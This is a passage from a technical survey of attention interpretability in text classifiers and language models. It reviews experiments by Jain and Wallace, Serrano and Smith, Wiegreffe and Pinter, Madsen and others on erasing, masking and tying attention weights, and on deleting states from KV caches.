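Swapping a BiLSTM for a projection changes much more than the mixing. A more direct test keeps the BiLSTM and pushes its states back towards their words. (Other experiments vary the encoder and erase attention weights, as Serrano and Smith did, or make the attention sparse, as Meister and colleagues did.)

Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty to the training loss, which they call tying. It is the average squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of the word at its position:

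(δ / n) Σ_i ‖h_i − x_i‖²

where δ sets its strength. The encoder can still use context, but it pays for every departure from the word. The penalty roughly doubled their estimate of the information that states share with their words on SST and IMDB. Classification suffered little, with F1 on IMDB falling from 88.3 to 87.1 (here out of 100).

The predictions then depended far more on how the attention weights were distributed. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned weights with equal ones at test time, the ordinary model lost 10.0 points of F1 on IMDB and the tied model lost 56.2. The losses were 2.8 and 7.0 points on SST, and 2.3 and 3.3 on AG News, so the effect varies a lot between tasks.

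They also found a likely reason. The output layer is linear, so the score z is a weighted average of the scores that the individual positions would produce on their own. In the ordinary model, many positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same prediction alone as the whole text did. On AG News, the average probability from a single position was 0.89 in the ordinary model and 0.62 in the tied one. If the state at "the" already encodes the prediction for the whole sentence, shifting weight from "terrible" to "the" barely changes the output, and we can't infer anything about the word "the" from a large weight on its position.

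This is good evidence for Jain and Wallace's hypothesis, since only the penalty changed and the encoder stayed recurrent. But Tutek and Šnajder did not measure whether tying brings attention closer to gradients. Jukić and colleagues applied the same penalty and measured the agreement among four importance measures that don't use attention. In the BiLSTM, the average τ rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on SST and from 0.47 to 0.60 on IMDB. Jukić and colleagues suspect that heavy mixing also makes it hard for gradient-based methods to trace importance back to the words. If so, some of the poor agreement between attention and gradients in an ordinary BiLSTM comes from the gradients.

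### Giving the LSTM's weights to a network that sees single words

The strongest reply to Jain and Wallace comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter. They found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing, but proposed a different test, without correlations, of whether the weights carry information about words. They took a trained LSTM's weights for each text and imposed them on a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every word in isolation. The MLP had to combine its word vectors using the imposed weights in both training and testing.

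They compared equal weights, weights the MLP learned, and the LSTM's weights. The last column below gives the full LSTM's F1 score for reference.

| Dataset | MLP, equal weights | MLP, self-learned weights | MLP, LSTM's weights | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.902 |

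The LSTM's weights were the best of the three on every dataset. The MLP using them scored close to the full LSTM, and slightly above it on IMDb. This MLP also beat an LSTM with equal weights on all four datasets, though on SST only by 0.824 to 0.822.

Suppose mixing in a BiLSTM moved the information about each word one position later, as in the shifted encoder from the translation example. Attention would put a large weight on the word after "terrible", because the state there holds the information about "terrible". The LSTM would classify well, but the MLP should do badly, because it has no such state and would receive a large weight on whatever word came next and a small one on "terrible". Since the MLP did well, the LSTM's large weights must mostly have fallen on positions whose own words were useful, unless the weights helped in some other way.

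The diabetes result is the clearest. The notes average 1,858 words, of which a few strongly indicate the diagnosis. The LSTM's weights emphasize these words, which have little influence under equal weights. The SST result adds little, because the LSTM's weights beat the self-learned ones by only 0.007, a difference that about a dozen of the 1,725 test sentences could produce.

When the MLP learns its own weights, a word's attention score depends only on the word itself, so it is the same wherever the word occurs. The LSTM can use context to score "good" differently in "not good" and in "very good". This may be why its weights work better, and it would be a legitimate advantage, since a word's importance does depend on its neighbours.

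The low correlations are compatible with the MLP's success. A τ of 0.37 depends on how all the words in a review are ranked, while the MLP can do well if a few useful words receive most of the weight. The experiments also concern different models. The gradients measure how the LSTM's output responds to each word. The MLP's score shows that the heavily weighted words are good evidence for the label, but the LSTM may have based its prediction on information from other words contained in the states at those positions.

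### Weights that give away the label

The LSTM processes the whole text before the model computes the attention weights, so the weights themselves might encode the label for the MLP. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their extreme example, attention selects the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the network can then classify correctly from the position of the weight, without using the meaning of any word.

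A network like the MLP, which adds up its word vectors and ignores their order, could still learn such a code. Suppose every review contains one "a" and one "the". The LSTM puts 0.9 on "a" and 0.1 on "the" in positive reviews, and the reverse in negative ones. The MLP can learn to count "a" as +1 and "the" as −1, so every positive review scores 0.8 and every negative one −0.8. With equal weights, every review would score 0. The LSTM's weights would look very helpful, although neither word has anything to do with the review's sentiment.

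Bai and colleagues showed that models can learn codes of this kind. They trained classifiers on IMDB reviews, using attention that computed its weights from the entire review but could place them only on the first five words and four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". These tokens appeared in every review, so they carried no information about it. A model that simply summed the weighted vectors put 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on the other three letters in negative ones. A model with a more complex network after the attention layer put 17% of its attention on the four letters in positive reviews and 85% in negative ones.

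Training in this setup puts unusually strong pressure on the model to encode the label in its attention weights, because most of each review lies outside the five permitted words and only the weights can carry information from the rest to the output. An ordinary LSTM doesn't need to do this, because its states can carry the context themselves. It might still do so incidentally, since it computes the weights from states that may already contain the label.

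Wiegreffe and Pinter's results offer some evidence against a large leak. Jain and Wallace had found that shuffling or deliberately altering attention weights often leaves a prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter followed this up by training LSTMs to imitate the original predictions with very different attention weights. These LSTMs also processed the whole text, so their weights could have leaked the label too. Yet when the MLP used those weights, its F1 was only 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDb, well below its scores with equal weights. Access to context is evidently not enough to make weights useful to the MLP. On the anemia notes, however, the imitating LSTM's weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931), so this test doesn't distinguish good weights from bad ones on every dataset.

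Retraining a network on the weighted input can't rule out a leak, because the new network can learn to read whatever the weights encode. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about methods that train one network to select the important parts of an input and another to classify from the selection. One such method classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image, because the selecting network had recognised the digit and encoded it in the choice of pixel. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which a selection can't leak like this, and shows that existing selection methods did not meet them.

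Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to evaluate selections with a network trained on random subsets of the input. Because this network was not trained on the code, it can use only what the selected parts themselves contain. Bai and colleagues tried a similar remedy for attention, training the later layers under random attention weights, then freezing them and training only the attention. In the summing model, the share of attention on the four meaningless letters fell to 7% for positive reviews and 21% for negative ones. The guided MLP could likewise be trained under random attention weights and given the LSTM's weights only at test time. If it kept its advantage over equal weights, a learned code could not explain that advantage. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same source of weights in training and testing, so their experiment does not rule out a learned code.

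Jain and colleagues ran an experiment in the opposite direction, which avoids the leak. They took word scores from a logistic regression on the hospital records, which ignores word order, and used the scores' absolute sizes to set the attention weights over an LSTM's states. These weights therefore depend on the words alone, not their context. An LSTM trained with these weights predicted about as well as one with learned attention. For readmission to hospital, both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for an LSTM without attention. The states may have stayed close enough to their words for word-level weights to suit them. But if every state held much the same summary of the record, almost any weights would have worked, and Jain and colleagues did not include equal weights for comparison.

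## Zeroing attention weights and counting changed decisions

Serrano and Smith set some of the attention weights in a trained classifier to zero and checked whether it still chose the same class. With a recurrent encoder, the class often stayed the same until they had zeroed the weights on a large share of the hidden states, including the largest weights. It changed sooner with a convolutional encoder and soonest with no encoder. We would expect this order if recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions, but it could also arise if classifiers without an encoder make less certain decisions.

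### Twenty-four classifiers

The four datasets differ in length, subject and number of classes.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average words | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Topic of a question | 10 | 104 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Rating of a film review | 10 | 395 | 16.2 |
| Amazon | Rating of a product review | 5 | 73 | 4.3 |
| Yelp | Rating of a business review | 5 | 125 | 7.0 |

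Serrano and Smith built two kinds of network. The hierarchical attention network has two attention layers. One combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the other combines the sentence vectors into a vector for the whole text. The flat attention network has a single attention layer over all the words. They trained each kind with a bidirectional recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that reaches two neighbours on either side, and with no encoder. Training these on each of the four datasets produced 24 models, 16 of which have an encoder.

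Weights were erased only in the last attention layer, so a "position" is a word in the flat networks and a sentence in the hierarchical ones. Without an encoder, the flat network applies attention directly to word embeddings, and each sentence vector in the hierarchical network depends only on the words in that sentence.

An erasure takes three steps.

1. Set the chosen attention weights to zero.
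2. Divide the remaining weights by their total so that they sum to 1 again.
3. Compute the new weighted sum and run only the classification layer on it.

The second step keeps the weighted sum from shrinking towards zero, which never happens in training. Because the encoder doesn't run again, the remaining states still contain any information they took from the erased positions. The test therefore measures how much the classifier depends on a hidden state, which can differ from how much it depends on the word at that position.

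The classification layer is linear, which lets us work out exactly when an erasure flips the decision. Let m_j be the margin by which the classifier would prefer the chosen class to some rival if position j had all the attention. The margin for the whole text is then the weighted average Σ_j α_j m_j. After an erasure it is

Σ_kept α_j m_j / Σ_kept α_j

where both sums run over the positions that remain. The denominator is positive, so the rival overtakes the chosen class only if the remaining positions favour the rival on balance. If every position on its own would favour the chosen class, no erasure can flip the decision as long as one position is left, however large the erased weights are.

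### Erasing one weight

Serrano and Smith first erased the position with the largest weight and, separately, a random other position from the same text. They measured how far each erasure moved the class probabilities from p to q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_k p_k log(p_k / a_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k log(q_k / a_k)

where a_k is the average of p_k and q_k. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

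Erasing the top position moved the probabilities further than erasing the random one in the vast majority of texts. In most of the exceptions, the two weights had been nearly equal. But the two erasures often differed very little in the size of their effect, including in many texts where the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4.

Few decisions changed at all. The next table shows the percentage of test texts with each outcome for the recurrent hierarchical networks.

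| Dataset | Neither erasure flips | Only the top weight flips | Only the random weight flips | Both flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 89.6 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| IMDB | 84.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Amazon | 87.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Yelp | 87.7 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When only one of the two erasures flipped the decision, it was about three to nine times as likely to be the erasure of the top weight as that of the random one. Attention is therefore informative about which states matter. The first column surprised Serrano and Smith because these networks usually attend over ten or fewer sentences. In a review of four sentences, the largest weight is at least a quarter of the total, yet erasing it usually doesn't change the classifier's decision.

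### Erasing until the decision changes

To test whether the highly weighted states matter as a group, which a single erasure can't show, Serrano and Smith erased positions one after another from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ideally they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set that flips the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset of positions, so they compared four rankings with each other: random order, attention weight, gradient, and gradient multiplied by attention weight.

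The gradient here is taken with respect to the attention weight, not the word embedding as in Jain and Wallace's experiments. It measures how fast the probability P_A of the chosen class A rises as the weight on position i grows. For a linear classification layer it works out as

∂P_A/∂α_i = P_A (w_A · h_i − Σ_k P_k w_k · h_i)

where w_k is the output layer's vector for class k. States that support the chosen class most strongly come first, and states that speak against it come last. The weight α_i does not appear as a factor, unlike in the gradients of the previous experiments.

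In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order found a smaller set of weights that changed the decision when zeroed than the attention order did for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order usually found smaller sets than the random order, but the two orders that used gradients often found much smaller ones. They also tended to remove less attention than the attention order did, often by around 0.25 of the total or more. So the rankings differ near the top, and not only among the many positions with tiny weights.

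Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't distinguish a state that supports the decision from one that opposes it. If a mostly positive review contains one strong complaint, the complaint may deserve a large weight, but erasing it strengthens the positive decision. Erasing states in order of attention weight wastes erasures on such states. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test defines importance strictly, in terms of which class wins, and that a large weight might instead mark a state that pushes towards any class.

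The effect of zeroing a single attention weight depends on the weight's size as well as the sign of its gradient. In 14 of the 24 models, zeroing the weight with the largest gradient flipped the decision less often than zeroing the largest weight, presumably because a state can support the decision strongly and still have almost no weight. In all 24 models, zeroing the weight with the largest product of gradient and weight flipped the decision more often than zeroing the largest weight.

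Under every order, many decisions changed only after many positions had been removed. For some combinations of model, dataset and order, the median text kept its class until all or nearly all positions had been removed. When no position is left, Serrano and Smith give the classifier a vector of zeros, so a flip at that point gives no information about the last state. A text may never flip if its class is the one the classifier assigns to the zero vector. The analysis leaves out texts that never flip, so the published fractions exclude some of the decisions that were hardest to change.

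### The same test with less mixing

Serrano and Smith suspected that their recurrent encoders spread evidence from a few informative words across many hidden states, and cited the off-by-one alignments in translation as a related effect. If the encoders do spread evidence this way, decisions should change after fewer attention weights are zeroed when the encoder can carry information only a short distance, or not at all.

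The ranked test showed the same pattern. Decisions flipped much earlier in the flat convolutional networks than in the flat recurrent ones, and even earlier in those without an encoder. On Amazon reviews, the encoderless flat network had the longest tail of late flips, but only 0.5% to 12.4% of its texts, depending on the erasure order, needed more than half their positions erased.

Serrano and Smith publish their full single-erasure results, which quantify the comparison. In this table for the flat networks, the last three columns show the percentage of texts for which the decision changes after one erasure.

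| Dataset | Encoder | Accuracy | Random position | Top by attention | Top by gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Recurrent | 75.5 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| | Convolutional | 73.1 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| | None | 72.3 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| IMDB | Recurrent | 49.1 | 0.2 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| | Convolutional | 48.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| | None | 45.4 | 0.6 | 27.9 | 36.8 |
| Amazon | Recurrent | 56.6 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
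| | Convolutional | 54.4 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 35.4 |
| | None | 50.2 | 4.1 | 27.3 | 39.7 |
| Yelp | Recurrent | 62.3 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| | Convolutional | 60.7 | 1.5 | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| | None | 58.2 | 2.7 | 15.5 | 28.6 |

In the last column, the share of flips rises from recurrent to convolutional to no encoder on all four datasets. The attention column follows the same order on three of them and reverses it on Yahoo Answers, where the network without an encoder often had one position whose removal would change the decision, but that position didn't have the largest attention weight. The gap is even wider for the convolutional network on Amazon, where removing the top position by attention flips 8.1% of decisions and removing the top position by the product flips 35.4%. Mixing can't explain this gap because the test concerns the states themselves, so the attention weight was a poor guide to which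 state mattered.

The pattern is weaker in the hierarchical networks. On Yahoo Answers, zeroing the top weight changes 4.5% of decisions in the convolutional version and 9.2% in the recurrent one. Serrano and Smith point out that these texts have few sentences, so a window of two sentences on either side covers much of the text. Without an encoder, zeroing the top sentence's weight changes 20.7% to 41.4% of decisions, compared with 9.2% to 14.4% for the recurrent networks.

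### What it means when nothing changes

In the earlier three-token example, the attention weights were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Erasing position three and renormalizing gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying these by the mixing matrix gives token shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Token three still supplies a fifth of the context vector through the states at positions one and two, even though its own position has zero weight.

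That fifth can be enough to preserve a decision. Suppose token three is strong evidence for a positive review (+3), token two is neutral (0), and token one is mild evidence against (−1). The decision is positive if the total is positive.

| | With mixing | Without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| State at position three erased | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| Token three's embedding set to zero, weights unchanged | −0.17 | −0.10 |

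Both models' decisions turn negative when token three is removed from the input. Erasing the hidden state at position three has the same effect only in the model that doesn't mix. In the mixing model, the decision stays positive because the state at position two contains enough information from token three to outweigh token one.

A decision may survive an erasure because other states hold the same information. The erased state may also have done little to support the decision, for example because it favoured all the classes about equally. Or the text may repeat itself. A review that calls a film "terrible" in one sentence and "a waste of time" in another stays negative if either sentence is removed, even in a model with no mixing. Serrano and Smith make this last point about Yahoo questions on sport, where any one of several sentences may be enough to identify the topic.

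Deleting words from the input helps tell these cases apart. If we remove "terrible" from the review and run the whole model again, no state can contain it. If the decision now flips but did not when we erased the state, that means other states carried the word's information. If the decision still holds, we can delete "waste" too. If it flips only when we delete both words, that suggests the text contains repeated evidence.

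All the models for a dataset classify the same texts, so repetition in those texts can't easily explain the difference between encoders. Serrano and Smith conclude that a weight on a contextualized state doesn't necessarily correspond exactly to the original token. They think this may partly explain why decisions in their recurrent models, and in Jain and Wallace's, depended so little on individual states.

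### Spread evidence or weaker decisions

Decisions in the encoderless models might also flip sooner because they were less stable to begin with. Without an encoder, each word has the same vector in every text, and these vectors alone have to encode the decision. Serrano and Smith found that random erasure also flipped decisions sooner in these models, especially on Amazon, and took this as a sign of more brittle decision boundaries. Amazon has by far the most documents for each word in its vocabulary, so the same embedding is used in many reviews with different ratings.

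A decision is hard to flip if the average of the margins m_j is large or if the margins at different positions are similar. A brittle model has a small average margin. A model that mixes heavily has similar margins everywhere, so removing some of them leaves the average about the same. Random erasures don't distinguish a large average from similar margins, because both make a flip less likely.

The convolutional networks provide better evidence because their accuracy is only 0.9 to 2.4 points below that of the recurrent networks, and their decisions don't depend on the embeddings alone. On Amazon, the share of decisions that one well-chosen erasure can flip rises from 11.4% to 35.4% when a convolution replaces the recurrent encoder. Removing the convolution as well lowers accuracy by another 4.2 points but raises the share only to 39.7%. Most of the increase therefore occurs between two models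 of similar accuracy. This favours mixing as the explanation, although two equally accurate models can still differ in confidence, and Serrano and Smith don't report average margins.

Tutek and Šnajder's tying penalty supports the same conclusion, since it made predictions depend more on the attention weights without changing the type of encoder.

Serrano and Smith could have settled much of this by also deleting words from the input. In a flat network without an encoder, a word's attention score depends only on that word, so deleting the word is the same as erasing its state. The two operations differ in a recurrent network, where each state mixes information from several words. If word deletions flipped the recurrent network's decisions about as often as the encoderless network's, this mixing would explain the gap. If they flipped the recurrent network's decisions less often, those decisions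 would simply be more robust.

### Masking words and training again

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, removed words instead of states. They used BiLSTM classifiers with attention and datasets from Jain and Wallace's study. After training a model, they took the 10% of words in each text with the largest attention weights, replaced them with a mask symbol, and trained a new model on the masked texts. They then recomputed the attention weights, masked the next 10%, and continued until every word was masked. If words with large weights are useful, performance should fall faster than when words are masked at random.

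Retraining on masked texts ensures that they are no longer unlike the classifier's training data. Recomputing the weights at every step accounts for texts that express the same sentiment more than once. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked". After "great" is masked, a new model can learn to use "liked", so performance stays high even though the first ranking was right. The new model's attention should then move to "liked", so that the next round masks it.

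Madsen and colleagues turn each result into a percentage. They take the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the importance measure, then divide it by the area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked. A score of 0 means the measure does no better than random masking, and 100 would mean that performance immediately drops to its level with every word masked.

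| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

Attention beats random masking on every dataset, though only narrowly on the anemia notes, where the confidence interval extends down to 0.8. Madsen and colleagues count it among the best measures on every dataset except SST. These models all have recurrent encoders, which mix information across positions, but the mixing did not break the link between a position's weight and the word at that position. If it had, masking words by attention weight should have done no more harm than masking random words.

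This result is compatible with Serrano and Smith's because masking a word removes it from every state, while zeroing a weight removes only one state and leaves information about the word in the others. A recurrent classifier can put its largest weight on the state at "terrible", depend heavily on the word "terrible", and still make the same decision without that state.

The masking test trains a new model at each step, so it evaluates a type of model on a task and can't show which words one trained classifier used for one decision. Masking can also reveal the label. If researchers mask "bad" only in negative reviews, because the measure marked it as important there, then a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the next model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues note that such leaks raise performance, so they can make an importance measure look worse than it is but not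 better. Performance tended to drop most within the first 10% or 20% of words masked, which suggests that the rankings are most reliable for the highest-ranked words.

### Deleting stored states from language models

Recent work on language models allows a direct comparison between erasing states and deleting words. A text generator stores the key and value vectors for each position in each layer in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Removing a passage's vectors from the cache stops all new tokens from attending to that passage, as zeroing the weights would. But the cache still holds vectors for later positions that the model computed while the passage was visible. Recomputing those vectors without the passage has the same effect as deleting the words from the text.

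If an assistant has read a long document and one paragraph turns out to be wrong, dropping that paragraph's vectors takes almost no computation, while recomputing everything after it can be slow. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on Qwen3-8B, using texts that gave two "magic numbers" for the same key. They erased the earlier one and asked the model for the number. Recomputing the rest of the text gave near-perfect answers. Dropping the erased sentence's vectors and moving the others up to close the gap could fail completely, because the erased text could still affect the answer through the later states. Recomputing 15% of the later text, either just after the erased sentence or just before the question, did not reliably fix this.

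A much smaller repair can work if it is in the right place. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test on five models and recomputed the passages most closely related to the question. The models gave the right answer in 89.6% to 100% of cases when only 2% of the later text was recomputed. The other 98% of the later states could keep traces of the deleted sentence, usually without making the answer wrong. Recomputing isolated relevant tokens worked far worse than recomputing whole passages, by more than 80 percentage points on two of the models for the same amount of computation.

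*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of removal. Its texts state some facts and later update them. One text says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The researchers hid the old record about the creator and asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records. The answer is Dark Horse Comics, but the record linking Abe Sapien to Mignola is no longer accessible.

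They compared three ways of hiding the old records. The first left the later states unchanged. The second recomputed the later states with the old records hidden, keeping every token at its original position. The third removed the old records' vectors and shifted the later ones to fill the gap without recomputing their content, to check whether moving tokens does harm by itself. The table gives the percentage of 600 such questions that each model answered correctly.

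| Model | Nothing hidden | Hidden, later states kept | Hidden, later states recomputed | Hidden, later states shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |

Hiding the records' own states lowers scores by 6 to 15 points, and recomputing the later states without the records lowers them by a further 20 to 41. Most of the records' influence on these answers therefore ran through later positions, so someone who only zeroed the attention to the records would wrongly conclude that the models hardly needed them. The objection about brittle decisions doesn't apply here, because each row compares the same model on the same questions. In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer, such as the company's name, was still in the visible text, and almost all of the loss from deleting the records and recomputing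 occurred in those cases. The later states were therefore probably preserving the connection between the facts, and not just the name.

Later states can also preserve a conclusion. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", together with an order's status. Li then changed the status and updated only the vectors at that position. The decision still followed the old status. In Llama-3.1-8B, the update produced −0.028 of the change that a full recomputation produced, while recomputing everything after the status produced all of it (1.0). Li also kept the status fixed and changed one token of the rule so that the correct decision was reversed. Transplanting the later states carried over the reversed decision even though the status in the text was the same, so those states must have held more than a copy of the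 status.

How much a model depends on the original position also varies with whether it reasons before deciding. When Li let an 8-billion-parameter model reason step by step first, updating the status alone was enough. He attributes this to the model rereading the field as it reasons.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately relies on later states to carry information from earlier reasoning. The researchers trained models to write a short summary after each block of reasoning, and the system then deletes the block's vectors. The model computes the summary's vectors while the block is still visible. When the researchers recomputed them from the summary's text alone, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points. The summary's words were the same in both cases, so the difference came from information the original vectors had absorbed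 from the deleted reasoning.

Deletion can be exact if a system prevents such absorption. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a memory in which deleting a block leaves the same state as if the model had never encoded it. In 40 test conditions, the share of correct retrievals was between 0.03 and 0.82 with the block in place and at most 0.003 after it was deleted. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed accuracy by no more than 0.04. Like the classifiers without an encoder, this memory has no other stored states that could carry the deleted information.

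An ordinary cache retains only some information about an event after that event's vectors are removed. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) gave models one event stating that register S is online and a later one stating only that register M mirrors S. They removed the first event's vectors and asked about M, then repeated the test with S offline to see whether the answer depended on the missing event. Qwen3-8B's answer changed between the two versions in 99 cases, and it followed the removed value in all 99. But in a repetition with 256 pairs, the answer changed in only 131. Two-way values such as online or offline survived well, but accuracy fell towards chance for choices among four or eight values, and three-digit numbers never survived.

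The wording also affected accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 80% of the time when M "mirrors" S but only 55% of the time, close to guessing, when M "tracks" S. Yet a linear classifier trained on the stored vectors recovered the value at least 99% of the time with every wording tested. So information can remain in other states without the model using it, and finding it there does not prove that it kept a decision from changing.

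Cai and Cai also warn against concluding that a source was unnecessary just because removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. In the records they examined of AI agents at work, the removed value had usually survived because the agent had written it down again in plain text.

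## Sparse attention that does not pick out a few words

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every hidden state contributes to the context vector. Sparse attention can set most weights to zero, so that a decision depends on only a few states. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed a sparse replacement for softmax partly because it could make a model more interpretable by identifying what is potentially relevant to a decision. Meister and colleagues tested this idea on text classifiers and found that attending to only a few states did not mean that only a few words were influential. They also concluded that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to the words, but their numbers support this second conclusion much less.

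### Weights of exactly zero

Sparsemax takes a list of scores z and returns the closest list of non-negative weights p that sum to 1:

sparsemax(z) = argmin_p ‖p − z‖²

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score z_i and replaces negative results with zero, so each weight is p_i = max(0, z_i − τ). The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1.

Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, added a setting λ that controls how sparse the weights are. They called the result sparsegen:

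sparsegen(z) = argmin_p ‖p − g(z)‖² − λ‖p‖²

Here g transforms each score separately, and λ can be any number below 1. With g(z) = z and λ = 0, sparsegen is the same as sparsemax. A positive λ favours a large ‖p‖, which is largest when one position has all the weight. Laha and colleagues show that sparsegen equals sparsemax applied to g(z)/(1 − λ). Raising λ therefore spreads the scores further apart, so more of them fall below the threshold.

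Suppose the positions in the earlier three-token example have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Sparsemax subtracts 0.4 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Sparsegen with λ = 0.5 doubles the scores and subtracts 1.4, so all the weight goes to position three. Multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix M gives the token shares.

| Function | Weights on positions 1, 2, 3 | Shares of tokens 1, 2, 3 |
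|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.16, 0.30, 0.54 | 0.24, 0.33, 0.43 |
| Sparsemax | 0, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.14, 0.32, 0.54 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

Even when position three has all the weight, 40% of the context vector comes from the other two tokens.

Training with sparse attention might also change the mixing itself. If only a few states can reach the output, training may favour an encoder that collects evidence from the whole text in those states. Meister and colleagues suspect something similar, based on an experiment in which they pushed attention weights far from those of a trained model. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they kept the rest of a BiLSTM fixed, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained a new model with its weights pushed away in the same way. They infer that the new encoder had redistributed information among its states to suit the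 unusual weights.

### How many words influence one state

Meister and colleagues trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers on the IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups datasets, using softmax in some models and sparsemax in others. They measured the influence of token i on the state at position p by how strongly the length of that state responds to a small change in the token's embedding:

g_p(x_i) = ‖∂‖h_p‖/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂‖h_p‖/∂x_k‖

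They then summarized how widely the influence is spread with the normalized entropy

H = −Σ_i g_p(x_i) log g_p(x_i) / log n

where n is the number of tokens. H is 0 if a single token has all the influence and 1 if all tokens have the same influence. For state three in the example, with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, H is 0.82.

| Model | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
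| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

An entropy of 0.71 is high. In a review of 179 tokens, the IMDB average, a state would have this entropy if about 40 tokens influenced it equally and the rest had no influence. But it would also have this entropy if one token had 42% of the influence and the other 178 shared the rest equally. That token would have about 129 times as much influence as any other, and the position might represent it quite well. So the table shows that influence is far from confined to one token, but it doesn't rule out a dominant one.

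The entropy also doesn't depend on which token dominates. An encoder that stores the previous word at every position, as in the translation example, would have an entropy of 0 even though every weight would be on the wrong word.

Sparsemax lowers the entropy in five of the six comparisons, mostly by less than one standard deviation. These results do not support the suspicion that sparse attention makes encoders mix more. However, the figures are averages over states, which could hide extra mixing confined to the few states with non-zero weights.

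Gradient norms are an imperfect measure of mixing. This formula assigns no influence to a token that changes a state's direction but not its length. Meister and colleagues checked this by measuring the effect on each component of the state, and found nearly identical results. A harder problem is that the gradient can be small even when the state depends heavily on a word, if that word has pushed a gate or a tanh function close to its limit. Brunner and colleagues' gradient-based contributions in BERT have the same limitation.

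### Agreement with states and with words

Meister and colleagues also repeated Jain and Wallace's correlation analysis, for hidden states as well as words. The table shows the average Kendall's τ-b between attention weights and gradient-based importance.

| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
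| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
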